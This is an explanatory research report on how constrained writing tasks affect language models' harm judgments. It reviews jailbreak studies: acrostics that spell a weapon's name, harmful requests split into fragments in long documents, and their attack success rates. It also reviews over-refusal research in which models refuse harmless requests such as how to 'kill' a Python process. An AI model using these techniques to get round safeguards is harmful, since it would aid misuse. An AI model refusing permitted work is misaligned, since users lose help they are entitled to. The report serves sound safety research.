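# Constrained writing tasks and language models' judgments of harm

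## What constrained writing tasks are and how models judge harm

A constrained writing task is a request for text that must follow a stated rule of wording, layout, style or format. Poets have followed such rules for centuries, as in limericks, which have a set rhyme scheme, and acrostics, where the first letters of the lines spell a word. People now give these tasks to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as do companies whose software needs answers formatted as a list or a block of data. Most of these requests are harmless, but safety researchers study them because a model that refuses a harmful request when asked plainly will sometimes comply when the same request includes a rule about form.

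| Kind of task | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Required words | Write a fairy tale about a princess and a dragon that uses "replied" at least twice |
| Acrostic | Write four lines about the sea whose first letters spell WAVE |
| Completion | Finish the sentence "The best thing about a rainy Sunday is" |
| Transformation | Translate this soup recipe into Spanish |
| Requested style | Explain the tides to primary school pupils, with at least two metaphors |
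| Data format | List the pros and cons of supernatural powers, all in JSON (a layout that programs can read) |

The fairy tale and the JSON request follow IFEval examples that appear in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025). IFEval is a benchmark built from rules that a program can check. The request about tides combines two entries from a list of style constraints in *From Coarse to Fine* (2026). Researchers who train models to follow instructions sort such rules in their own ways. *SEIF* (2026), for instance, has five groups: lexical rules, layout, formatting, language, and special patterns such as a set number of placeholders. A program can count how often "replied" occurs without understanding the story, so a text can satisfy its rule whatever it is about. Completion and transformation tasks fit these groups less well. In these tasks, the user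 supplies part of the text, and any harm may be in that text while the instruction itself ("translate this") is ordinary.

A user can state a rule in the prompt, or software can enforce it. If a user writes "do not use commas", the model can break the rule or decline the whole request. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used prompts of this kind in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asking models to avoid certain words and punctuation marks. In constrained decoding, software blocks every next token that would break the required output format, so the model cannot disobey.

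### How a model writes, and what training adds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and special characters. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, software picks one, and the model repeats the computation with that token added to the text. It cannot erase earlier tokens, so it can only correct a bad start later in the answer.

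A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They examined poems it wrote in rhyming couplets. In about half of them, the model had candidate rhyme words active internally before it began the second line, and it wrote the line to lead up to one of them.

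Developers build these abilities in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including what it knows about dangerous things. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests and answers so that it does what a user asks. Safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests or answer them safely, usually through example answers and feedback from people who rate its output. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training and the related testing concentrate on open-ended requests, where a refusal (an answer that declines all or part of a request) is always a natural reply.

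### Why judging harm takes inference

A model's harm judgment is its assessment of whether fulfilling a request would help cause harm, and it needs one to refuse for the right reason. Looking for dangerous words is a poor way to make this judgment. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, the model refused because mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either substance on its own. A filter for forbidden words would miss the danger unless it blocked a word like "bleach", which would also block many legitimate advertisements.

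Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model arrived at its refusal by building an attribution graph, a map of the internal features that contributed to a chosen output token. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a concept a person can name. They traced back from the word "I", since this model's refusals usually open with a first-person apology. They also looked for refusal features using 200 varied harmful prompts. Features for particular dangers, which mostly respond to ordinary text, fed into more general features for harmful requests, which respond when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. Those general features then promoted refusal. When the researchers extracted features using pretraining data alone, very few concerned refusal. They tentatively suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects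 these into a general trigger.

This evidence comes from one model and a method that its developers say gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the bleach case does not depend on the method, because however the model works, it has to represent both substances and what they make together, and connect that with what the user wants written. A rule of form could interfere with any of these steps. It seems to have done so with an acrostic-like request in the same study, where the model spelled out a word before it had put together the word's meaning.

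### Two explanations from 2023, and the hypothesis under test

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse. The usual vocabulary for explaining jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023). The paper studied models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and proposed two ways that safety training fails.

Competing objectives arise when a model's abilities and what it has learned to do conflict with its safety goals. Training has rewarded the model both for following instructions closely and for declining harmful requests. Some prompts make it impossible to do both, and the model follows the instruction. Mismatched generalisation occurs when the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining includes verse, code, data files and many languages. If nearly all the examples of refusal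 were answers to plain questions in English, the model may be able to write in a given form without having learned to refuse in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself remove either problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The models they tested are long out of date, but the idea of mismatched generalisation has held up rather well. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) put the same requests, in a range of grammatical forms, to 16 openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model was less safe when requests took at least one other form than when they were imperatives ("write a..."). The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer at least once in ten tries rose by 15 to 71 percentage points from the imperative to the worst form. Three public datasets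 used to train such models are heavily skewed towards imperatives.

The rest of this report examines a more specific hypothesis, that a constraint moves the model from evaluating meaning to satisfying form. On this hypothesis, the model works on the well-defined problem set by the rule and gives less attention, or none, to whether it should do the task at all. Chen and colleagues come close to stating this in their work on multiple-choice questions, where they suggest that the model's problem changes from "Should I respond?" to which option fits best. Their question formats differed in the force of the instruction and the amount of elaboration required, as well as in whether they offered a choice, so Chen and colleagues present the results as evidence about behaviour and do not claim to have isolated a cause.

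The form-over-meaning hypothesis says that the model's evaluation of meaning suffers. Under competing objectives, a model could correctly judge a request to be harmful and comply anyway because the instruction outweighs that judgment. If the form-over-meaning hypothesis is right, getting the model to work out what the text means before it writes should bring refusals back. If the cause is a gap in training, examples of refusal in the missing form should be enough. If the instruction outweighs the model's judgment, neither remedy would clearly help unless it also changed the balance between following rules and declining. Nearly all the evidence starts with counts of unsafe answers, which cannot by themselves settle which explanation is correct.

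### How researchers measure the effect

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests whose answers a grader, usually another language model, marks as unsafe. Researchers can't learn much about a constraint's effect from the ASR for constrained requests alone, because the same requests might have succeeded just as often without it. They need a paired test, which compares the same content with and without the constraint.

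Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, give a good example of how to build one. Many requests in existing safety benchmarks already contain a style pattern, the part that sets the form of the answer, such as "create a list of" in the harmless request "create a list of healthy snacks". The team had a language model remove the style pattern from each benchmark request, using only words already in the original to prevent paraphrasing. They checked the result with an entailment model, a program that assesses whether one text follows from another, and dropped the 4% of requests from which nothing could be removed. That left 2,134 pairs, of which they inspected 100 by hand. They then ran both versions through 36 models and compared the two ASRs with a paired t-test, which uses the difference within each pair of results and ignores how much the models vary among themselves.

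One weakness of this design is that "Healthy snacks" is not really a request, so some of the difference between the two versions could come from the missing verb. Xiao and colleagues partly address this with a separate experiment in which they added their own style patterns, and the effect persisted. Klerings and colleagues avoid the problem because each of their variants is a full sentence with the original meaning. A language model wrote the variants, and the researchers inspected samples by hand.

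A sound test also needs harmless controls. Klerings and colleagues paired their 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on related subjects that sound risky but are not. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. In the small model Gemma-2 2B, the two grammatical forms with the most refusals of harmful requests (100% and 98%) also had the most refusals of harmless ones (25% and 30%). Part of what changes with the form therefore seems to be the model's general readiness to refuse. Results from the harmful requests alone would have made this look like better judgment.

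### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 harmful requests twice, once plainly and once with a required form for the answer. The plain versions produce 10 unsafe answers and the constrained versions produce 40, so the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 5% to 20%.

Because the test is paired, the researcher can compare the two results for each request. Suppose 8 requests got an unsafe answer both times, 2 only when plain, and 32 only when constrained. Only the 34 requests whose result changed give information about the rule's effect. If the rule made no difference, they should split about evenly, like coin tosses, and a split as lopsided as 32 to 2 would occur less than once in ten million trials. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, though several others remain.

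Both conditions need the same number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. They found published work that compared the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt. In the example, if each plain request had a 5% chance of an unsafe answer on every try, counting a request as successful when any of ten tries succeeded would give an ASR of about 40% with no constraint. Klerings and colleagues gave every form ten tries.

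The ASR also depends on what the grader counts. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight published graders on the same answers and got ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some graders counted any answer that did not refuse, while others required output that could plausibly do harm. This difference especially affects constrained tasks, because a model working under a difficult rule may produce an answer that is neither a refusal nor useful. If 25 of the 40 "unsafe" constrained answers were garbled, the real ASR would be 7.5% and most of the effect would be gone. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed that answers earlier researchers had counted as successes were often vacuous or incoherent. Their score is zero for a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is. On a scale from 0 to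 1, it came within about 0.01 of human ratings on average, while searching for refusal phrases overshot them by 0.48.

Constrained answers may lose content even when they are fluent. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave models harmless questions with harmless rules, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". The constrained answers kept only 49.8% of the factual claims in the unconstrained ones. Quality fell by an average of 3.5% when a grader scored the answers one at a time, but by 23% when it compared the two answers side by side. So a grader that scores constrained answers in isolation may well rate a thin answer as highly as a full one.

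Then there are plain mistakes by the grader. Call the share of truly unsafe answers that it catches its sensitivity, and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags its false-alarm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as:

observed ASR = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A grader with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would turn true rates of 5% and 20% into observed rates of 9.25% and 22%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 12.75, and a fourfold increase would look like a 2.4-fold one. The direction of the effect would stay the same because the grader has the same error rates in both conditions.

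Errors that differ between conditions are much worse. A grader might be perfect on plain answers but wrongly flag 30 of the 190 safe constrained answers because it misreads their form. If the true rate is 5% in both conditions, it will report 10 unsafe plain answers and 40 unsafe constrained ones, as in the example, even though the rule had no effect.

Grader error can also hide a real effect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them unsafe, as bullet lists, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, but some graders' verdicts changed with the format. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used grader, missed 12% of the unsafe answers in their original form and 36% when they were written as stories, while its false alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. If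 stories are the constrained condition in the formula, these error rates would make a true rise from 5% to 20% look like a slight fall from 25.3% to 24.0%. The error rates come from only 100 answers, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Some graders are also less sensitive to style. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that most of eight graders barely changed their verdicts when only an answer's tone changed, though a few changed more.

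A researcher who knows a grader's error rates can correct much of the resulting error in the ASR. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend a standard correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the observed ASR, then divide by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. For the grader with 90% sensitivity and 5% false alarms, this corrects an observed ASR of 9.25% to 5%, and 22% to 20%. Without the correction, that grader overstates any true ASR below one third, and well-defended models tend to have ASRs in that range.

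The error rates have to be measured on hand-labelled answers from both conditions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case with the same 90% sensitivity and 5% false alarms, in which one version of a system is truly 2.0 points better than another. If the grader is three points less sensitive to the better version's answers, the measured difference is −0.25 points. Hand labels from the plain condition alone would not reveal this difference in sensitivity. For a rather poor grader with 90% sensitivity and 30% false alarms, and an observed rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues estimate that a confidence interval less than ten points wide requires only about 200 labelled answers.

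## How required and forbidden words affect a model's judgment

A lexical constraint is a user's requirement that a model include certain words in its answer. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (2024) measures compliance by the keyword coverage rate, the share of required words that appear in the answer. An answer with four of five required words scores 0.8.

A list of required words gives a model vocabulary but not the purpose of the text. Suppose a user asks for a sentence containing "bank", "branch", "current", "deposit" and "interest". A model could write "The bank's new branch pays interest on every deposit in a current account" or "A branch drifted on the current and came to rest against the bank, on a deposit of silt that was of great interest to the ducks." Both sentences use all five words, but the first is about savings and the second is about a river. No single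 word determines the topic, so the model has to find a reading that fits all five.

Even when the meaning of every required word is clear, the purpose of the text may not be. A list with "bleach", "ammonia" and "bathroom" could suit either a leaflet warning people never to mix the two chemicals or the advertisement that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write for Lindsey and colleagues. The model must infer the purpose from the combination of words and from anything else the user has said.

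When a user gives only a list of required words, the model can usually follow the instruction by writing something harmless. The risk is greater when the user also states a topic, or when the words leave only one plausible reading. A model focused on including every word might then write the text without considering how it could be used, as the form-over-meaning hypothesis predicts.

A search found no controlled experiment that gives models lists of required words and measures the harm in their answers, so the evidence on this kind of task is indirect. Researchers sometimes study both subjects separately. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (2024), for example, tests a method of steering a model's output on two tasks. In one, the model writes a sentence using words such as "dog", "run" and "field", and a program counts the words. In the other, the model must give harmless replies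 to people seeking harmful ones, and a second model scores the replies.

### What a single word can change

The closest controlled evidence comes from *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), a study of eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers added one alarming word, unrelated to what the user wanted, to the end of harmful requests. On 130 requests that all eight models had answered, the added word raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points. They also asked one model, Qwen3.5-4B, in a separate chat which word did not belong. On requests where it could nearly always name the word, its refusal rate still rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on the word's position.

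Adding ten of the most powerful words to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user was asking for. This suggests that the refusals were more than a reflex. The model seems to have looked for a purpose connecting the word with the rest of the request, as writing from a word list requires, and arrived at a bad one.

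Zhang and colleagues also took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points. Similar replacements in harmful requests lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, even though other language models judged that the meaning had stayed the same. The harmfulness of the answers rose much less, by at most 0.04 on an automatic grader's measure.

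The words that affected refusals were not always the ones a person would expect. The researchers chose 24 words that they expected to reassure Qwen3.5-4B, in groups such as education and professional use, but no group reliably lowered refusals. The words' effects also differed among the eight models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for raising refusals in all of them.

### When no word signals a problem

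In those experiments the added word was irrelevant to the request. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) studied requests that raised a safety issue from the start but contained no word signalling it. They attached a note to 118 requests from an existing benchmark, saying that the user was a teenager. Of the requests, 43 concerned substance use or sexual content, and 75 asked for films or television series. A language model judged whether each answer was suitable for someone aged 13 to 17. It counted any title rated R or TV-MA, the American labels for adult material, as unsuitable, and any refusal as suitable.

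All six models did worse on the film and television requests. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, with no unsuitable answers in the first group and 80% in the second. Some requests in the first group, such as one for the ingredients of an Aperol Spritz, would be fine from an adult, so the model could evidently use the note about age, but it mostly didn't when the request sounded innocent.

The two groups differ in subject as well as vocabulary, so Misra and colleagues changed one word in each of the 75 film and television requests. For example, "engaging TV series" became "explicit TV series". The user was still a teenager who needed an answer suitable for their age. The table gives the percentage of unsuitable answers.

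| Model | Original request | With "explicit" | With "naughty" | With "vulgar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-12B | 85.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.7 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.0 | 46.7 | 22.7 | 46.7 |

The words "explicit" and "naughty" made five of the six models safer, though the drop in unsuitable answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 could be due to chance. In Qwen3.5-27B, "naughty" turned 46 unsuitable answers into suitable ones and only 3 suitable answers into unsuitable ones. "Vulgar" had a weaker effect. Gemini 3 Flash, the sixth model, became much less safe with all three words.

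Much of the improvement came from refusals. The researchers sorted the answers of Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B and found that the original requests led almost entirely to recommendations, while the altered ones led to many more refusals, some followed by suitable titles. The judge counted every refusal as suitable, so the better scores are not good evidence that the models chose films for teenagers more carefully.

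Misra and colleagues caution that the new word may also change the request's meaning and the right response, and that the models may have reacted partly to a request that seemed more serious. This objection is substantial because someone who asks for explicit films wants something different from someone who asks for engaging ones, and a model that understood both requests perfectly would have a reason to refuse only the first. Gemini 3 Flash may simply have supplied what the user requested. But a change of meaning cannot explain the failures on the original requests, where the prompt stated the user's age and five of the six models gave unsuitable answers more than half the time. The strict rule about ratings probably inflates those figures, though it applied equally to every version.

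Misra and colleagues also studied Gemma-12B and Qwen3.5-4B with activation patching, which involves running a model on two versions of a prompt, copying its internal activity at a chosen layer from one run into the other, and seeing whether the answer changes. They used 51 pairs of requests whose tokens lined up exactly, and copied the activity at the position of the changed word. In the early layers, this raised or lowered the rate of unsuitable answers, depending on which version they copied from. The effect disappeared before the middle layers. Because early layers mostly handle individual words and their immediate context, they suggest that the models' judgments may rest partly on word associations.

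The patching result is weak support for that conclusion, which may still be right. As a model processes a prompt, it passes information about each word to later positions in the text. Copying activity at the word's own position would therefore stop having an effect after the early layers, however sophisticated the later processing was. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.5-4B on their own requests, activity at the added word barely predicted whether the model would refuse (correlation of about 0.2), while activity just before the answer predicted it fairly well (0.65). Most of the change at that later point came from late layers. So the model registers the word in early layers and determines how it affects refusal in late ones, and it could evaluate meaning to some extent in between.

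### How much work a word ban takes

A ban on words, by contrast, requires the model to find another way to say what it means. In the party game Taboo, for example, a player might have to describe a lighthouse without saying "light", "sea" or "ship". In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models. They did not test safety, so their results show only how difficult such rules are to follow.

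When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, at most 34% of the descriptions happened to avoid them. When the prompt included the ban, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 72.2% of its descriptions if it had to answer immediately, and in 97.4% if it could first reason in writing. Its verbatim use of forbidden words fell from 16.0% to 1.0%. People showed a similar difference, following the rules in 82.1% of spontaneous spoken descriptions and 97.5% of deliberate written ones, though each condition had only about 40 descriptions.

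The comparison between the two versions of gpt-oss-20b doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because only the reasoning version ran with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words already in its context. In common software the penalty covers the prompt, which listed the forbidden words, so the penalty may have helped by itself. The other model, Gemma 3 4B, is much smaller and reached 91.2% without a reasoning stage. How much processing a model needs to follow a word ban evidently depends a good deal on the model.

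Candussio and colleagues also used constrained decoding to block the forbidden words. The version of gpt-oss-20b without reasoning then used the word it was supposed to hint at in 17.5% of descriptions, up from 3.1%. The prompt had not expressly banned that word, but anyone who understood the game would avoid it. Enforcing the rule about form made the model worse at hinting at the word without saying it. However, human players guessed correctly from 38.1% of the descriptions written under blocking and only 23.4% of those written from the prompt alone.

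These results make it plausible that following a difficult rule about word choice takes up processing that a model needs to judge harm. They do not show this, because the experiments included nothing harmful for the models to judge. Reasoning might help by giving the model time to plan its wording and to notice what the text is for.

### Harmless requests refused because of a word

The opposite error is over-refusal. *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), is the classic test for it. It has 250 harmless questions that use alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. It also has 200 unsafe questions that differ from the harmless ones as little as possible ("kill a person"). The unsafe questions help identify models that do well on the harmless ones simply by answering everything.

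Röttger and colleagues read and labelled the answers themselves. Llama 2, Meta's open model at the time, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part when it ran with its original system prompt (the instructions a developer puts before a conversation). Without that prompt, it refused 14% outright and 15.6% in part. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright. The researchers attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models had become too sensitive to particular words and phrases.

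Some of the refusals show that the word "kill" affected the model's answer even though the model had recognised the question's harmless meaning. When asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to explain how to harm anyone "in a video game or in real life". When asked about killing time at an airport, it first objected to violence and then suggested ways to pass the time.

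Current models have largely solved XSTest, but they still refuse some harmless requests. In August 2026, Jordan put the XSTest questions to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of them (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the harmless requests in a newer benchmark, *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). To build it, the researchers had one language model write requests that looked dangerous and a second judge whether they were. They kept only requests that at least one model in a test pool refused, and people then checked the 1,100 requests in the test set. This selection deliberately makes the benchmark difficult, so its refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. Its requests are also more ambiguous than the Python question, so some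 of the refusals may reflect reasonable doubt about what the user wants.

A refusal may come from a separate filter run by the provider rather than from the model. Jordan found that such a filter stopped 13.0% of the FalseReject requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 15.7%. Researchers who want to study the model's harm judgment have to count the two groups separately.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended XSTest by labelling the word in each question that was likely to cause a refusal. All four models they tested answered every question that asked for a definition, although those questions name dangerous things. One of the models, Qwen2-VL, refused 48% of harmless questions about historical events. Whether a model refuses therefore depends on the kind of question as well as on the alarming word in it.

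### What the two errors have in common

When the teenager asks for a good film, nothing in the wording sounds dangerous, and the model overlooks a fact that should change its answer. When the programmer asks how to kill a process, "kill" sounds dangerous, and the model gives the word more weight than the harmless meaning, which it can often recognise. Too much caution could explain the refusals, and too little could explain the unsuitable film recommendations, but together these errors suggest that the model's judgment of harm depends too much on how a request sounds.

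However, models' refusals depend on more than particular words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to 2024 models while defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. These rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a term, and that roughly seven in eight refusals were of requests without one. A classifier given only these terms and any claims of authorisation could barely predict refusals, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One given a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests. Even statements that the work was authorised appear to have made refusal more likely. When Campbell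 and colleagues removed these statements from the requests that had them, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

Safety training may teach some of this. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained copies of the same models on the same harmful requests but varied the example answers. One set of answers opened with a stock apology and then explained the problem, while the other gave only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training with the apologies and 71% after training without them. Removing the apologies left its rate of compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test set and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim argue that when a stock phrase is repeated across many different requests, models learn to associate it with the words those requests share.

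The form-over-meaning hypothesis is complicated by another possibility: a word list could change a model's harm judgment by changing which words are in the prompt, without drawing attention away from meaning. A list of alarming words might make the model refuse a harmless story, and a list of bland ones might leave it with no sign that a request is harmful. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to use the same words in both conditions, once in an ordinary request and once as a list to include, with the purpose equally clear in each. If unsafe answers were still more common with the list, the vocabulary could not explain the difference.

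## Acrostics and completions, where writing starts before the meaning is clear

A list of required words shows the model every word before it starts to write, but an acrostic puzzle requires the model to work out the word from initials. If a user gives the phrase "Tigers Eat Apples" and asks for a sentence about whatever the initials spell, the word "tea" is nowhere in the prompt. A model might work out the word, and draw on what it knows about tea, before writing anything. It might instead copy the initials one at a time and have the word only after writing it, which means it starts its answer before it has a word to judge.

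In many acrostics, the model knows the word before it starts writing. When a user asks for four lines whose first letters spell WAVE, for example, the model only needs to fit the lines to that word. The best evidence on acrostics and harm comes from a puzzle in which the model had to work out the word, so it has little bearing on acrostic poems.

### How an attribution graph works

Lindsey and colleagues studied this puzzle with attribution graphs, the maps of internal features they also used for the bleach and ammonia request. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how to build these graphs.

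A language model has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each position. A single neuron usually has many unrelated functions, so observing individual neurons reveals little. The researchers therefore train a substitute for the neuron layers to reproduce their output. The substitute is made of features, which are easier to interpret because only a few are active at a time. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

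The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make its output match the original model's. They also fix the attention layers in the state they were in when the original model processed the prompt. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

influence of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

If A has an activity of 2 and its connection to B has a strength of 0.5, A contributes 1 to B's input. B's total input is the sum of such contributions. The researchers start from an output token, trace these influences back to the words of the prompt, and discard the minor ones. The remaining graph typically has a tenth of the original items and explains about a fifth less of the behaviour.

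The finished graph is a hypothesis, because the substitute model may produce the right output through different steps from the original. To test it, researchers turn features up or down in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as predicted. When Ameisen and colleagues switched features off, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions.

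Their introductory example is close to an acrostic. They gave a model the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an open bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Three main paths in the graph start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position. The paths then meet in a feature that promotes writing "DAG", though each also affects the output directly.

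A graph for "Tigers Eat Apples" might look much the same, with one path for T, one for E and one for A. Even if the paths met in a feature for writing "TEA", that feature would not have to be connected to the drink. The model could spell the word correctly using only features about letters.

### The acrostic request to Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a phrase whose first letters spelled the name of a weapon and asked it for instructions. The model wrote the word, began to answer and then refused. The researchers wanted to know why it did not refuse immediately, as it did when they made the same request directly.

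In the plain version, the weapon's name activated features for that weapon. Together with the word "make", these activated features for making it, which activated features for dangerous requests and then for refusal.

The graph for the acrostic had no such chain at the start. Separate operations extracted the initials in parallel, and each independently raised the probability of the finished word. The model never combined their results into an internal representation of the word, so it could not recognise the word as harmful until it had written it out. Its spelling mistakes fit this account. It nearly always got the first three letters right but had roughly a 10% chance of getting the ending wrong, which would be odd for such a common word if the model had already chosen it.

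Once the model had written the word, it could process it like any other word in the text, but it still did not refuse. Its next few tokens restated the request, and the graphs showed that they came mainly from copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal. The researchers looked for features related to harmful requests or refusals that were active on the newly written word, and found two plausible ones, at about 30% and 10% of their peak activity in the plain version.

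Their explanation is that the model had represented the object and a request for instructions, but had not combined them. In the harmless case, this would be like having "tea" and "how to make something" without "how to make tea". The combination appeared when the model restated the request in its answer, where the features for making the object rose to about 80% of their level in the plain version.

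The researchers tested this by activating one of those features on the spelled-out word, at ten times the strength it later reached naturally. Features for harmful requests became active, and the model could then refuse at once. Activating features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts did much less, and the probability of refusal was at most 6% at every strength they tried. The model therefore seems to have lacked the combined idea of making the weapon, and stronger attention to the word alone did not make up for that. Because the feature was activated at ten times its natural strength, the experiment shows that the combined idea can trigger a refusal, but not that its absence was the only obstacle.

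Even after restating the request, the model had only about a 5% chance of starting to refuse at that point. One word later, about 30% of its continuations backed out of answering. Once it named something specific, it nearly always finished the clause or sentence. It refused at the start of the next sentence, where features for harmful requests combined with features that mark a new sentence to produce the word "However". Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies, one to refuse and the other to finish the explanation it had started.

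The form-over-meaning hypothesis fits the spelling of the word very well, since the model could follow the rule without using the word's meaning. It fits the rest of the answer less well, because the model had finished with the initials after one word. The refusal was then delayed first because the model failed to connect the word with the request, and later because it tended to finish a sentence it had started. That tendency could affect any answer that starts badly, whether or not the user has set a rule of form.

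All of this comes from one request to one model. The graphs also take attention as given, so they can show what information moved between positions but not why. That gap matters because the supposed failure to connect the object with the request would be a failure of attention. When the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features and held attention fixed, the model refused without the "However". When they let attention change, the model went on answering. The refusal therefore depends in an important way on attention, which the graphs do not explain. The graphs also include only active features, so they cannot show directly why the refusal features stayed inactive.

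Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They broke down the score that determines how strongly one position attends to another into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. Their examples included completing a name, finding an antonym and answering a multiple-choice question, but they did not return to the acrostic.

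Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans what it will write, as it does with rhymes. A rhyme word has to make sense at the end of a whole line, which is hard to arrange without choosing the word early, whereas a model can copy initials one at a time. A model may be more likely to follow a rule of form without processing the meaning of the text when it can satisfy the rule piece by piece.

### Harm that appears only when the model combines the parts

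An acrostic is a small case of a wider problem, where no single part of a prompt is a harmful request but the parts together amount to one. Suppose one note in a long document mentions a cake ordered for Saturday, and another mentions that Nadia must not hear about it. Anyone who reads both will infer a surprise party, though neither note mentions one. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse a harmful aim that they have to infer this way.

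They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and prepared four versions of each. One version stated the request in full. The other three split it into two complementary fragments, a chain of three fragments that the model had to follow in order, or four fragments with an unstated link, like the surprise party, that the model had to supply. The final question was neutral and identical in every version. The researchers tested each version both alone and scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Only answers graded 5, meaning that they fulfilled the original harmful aim, counted as unsafe. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across 15 models, in per cent.

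| How the request appeared | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Two fragments | 40 | 54 | 55 |
| Chain of three fragments | 46 | 57 | 59 |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 48 | 60 | 60 |

Most of the effect appeared with no added text, so models losing track of a long document cannot explain most of it. Dividing the request in two raised the ASR from 0% to 40%, and more elaborate divisions added only a few points. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens, the ASR was 22% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 44% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 89% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since replaced all three with newer models.

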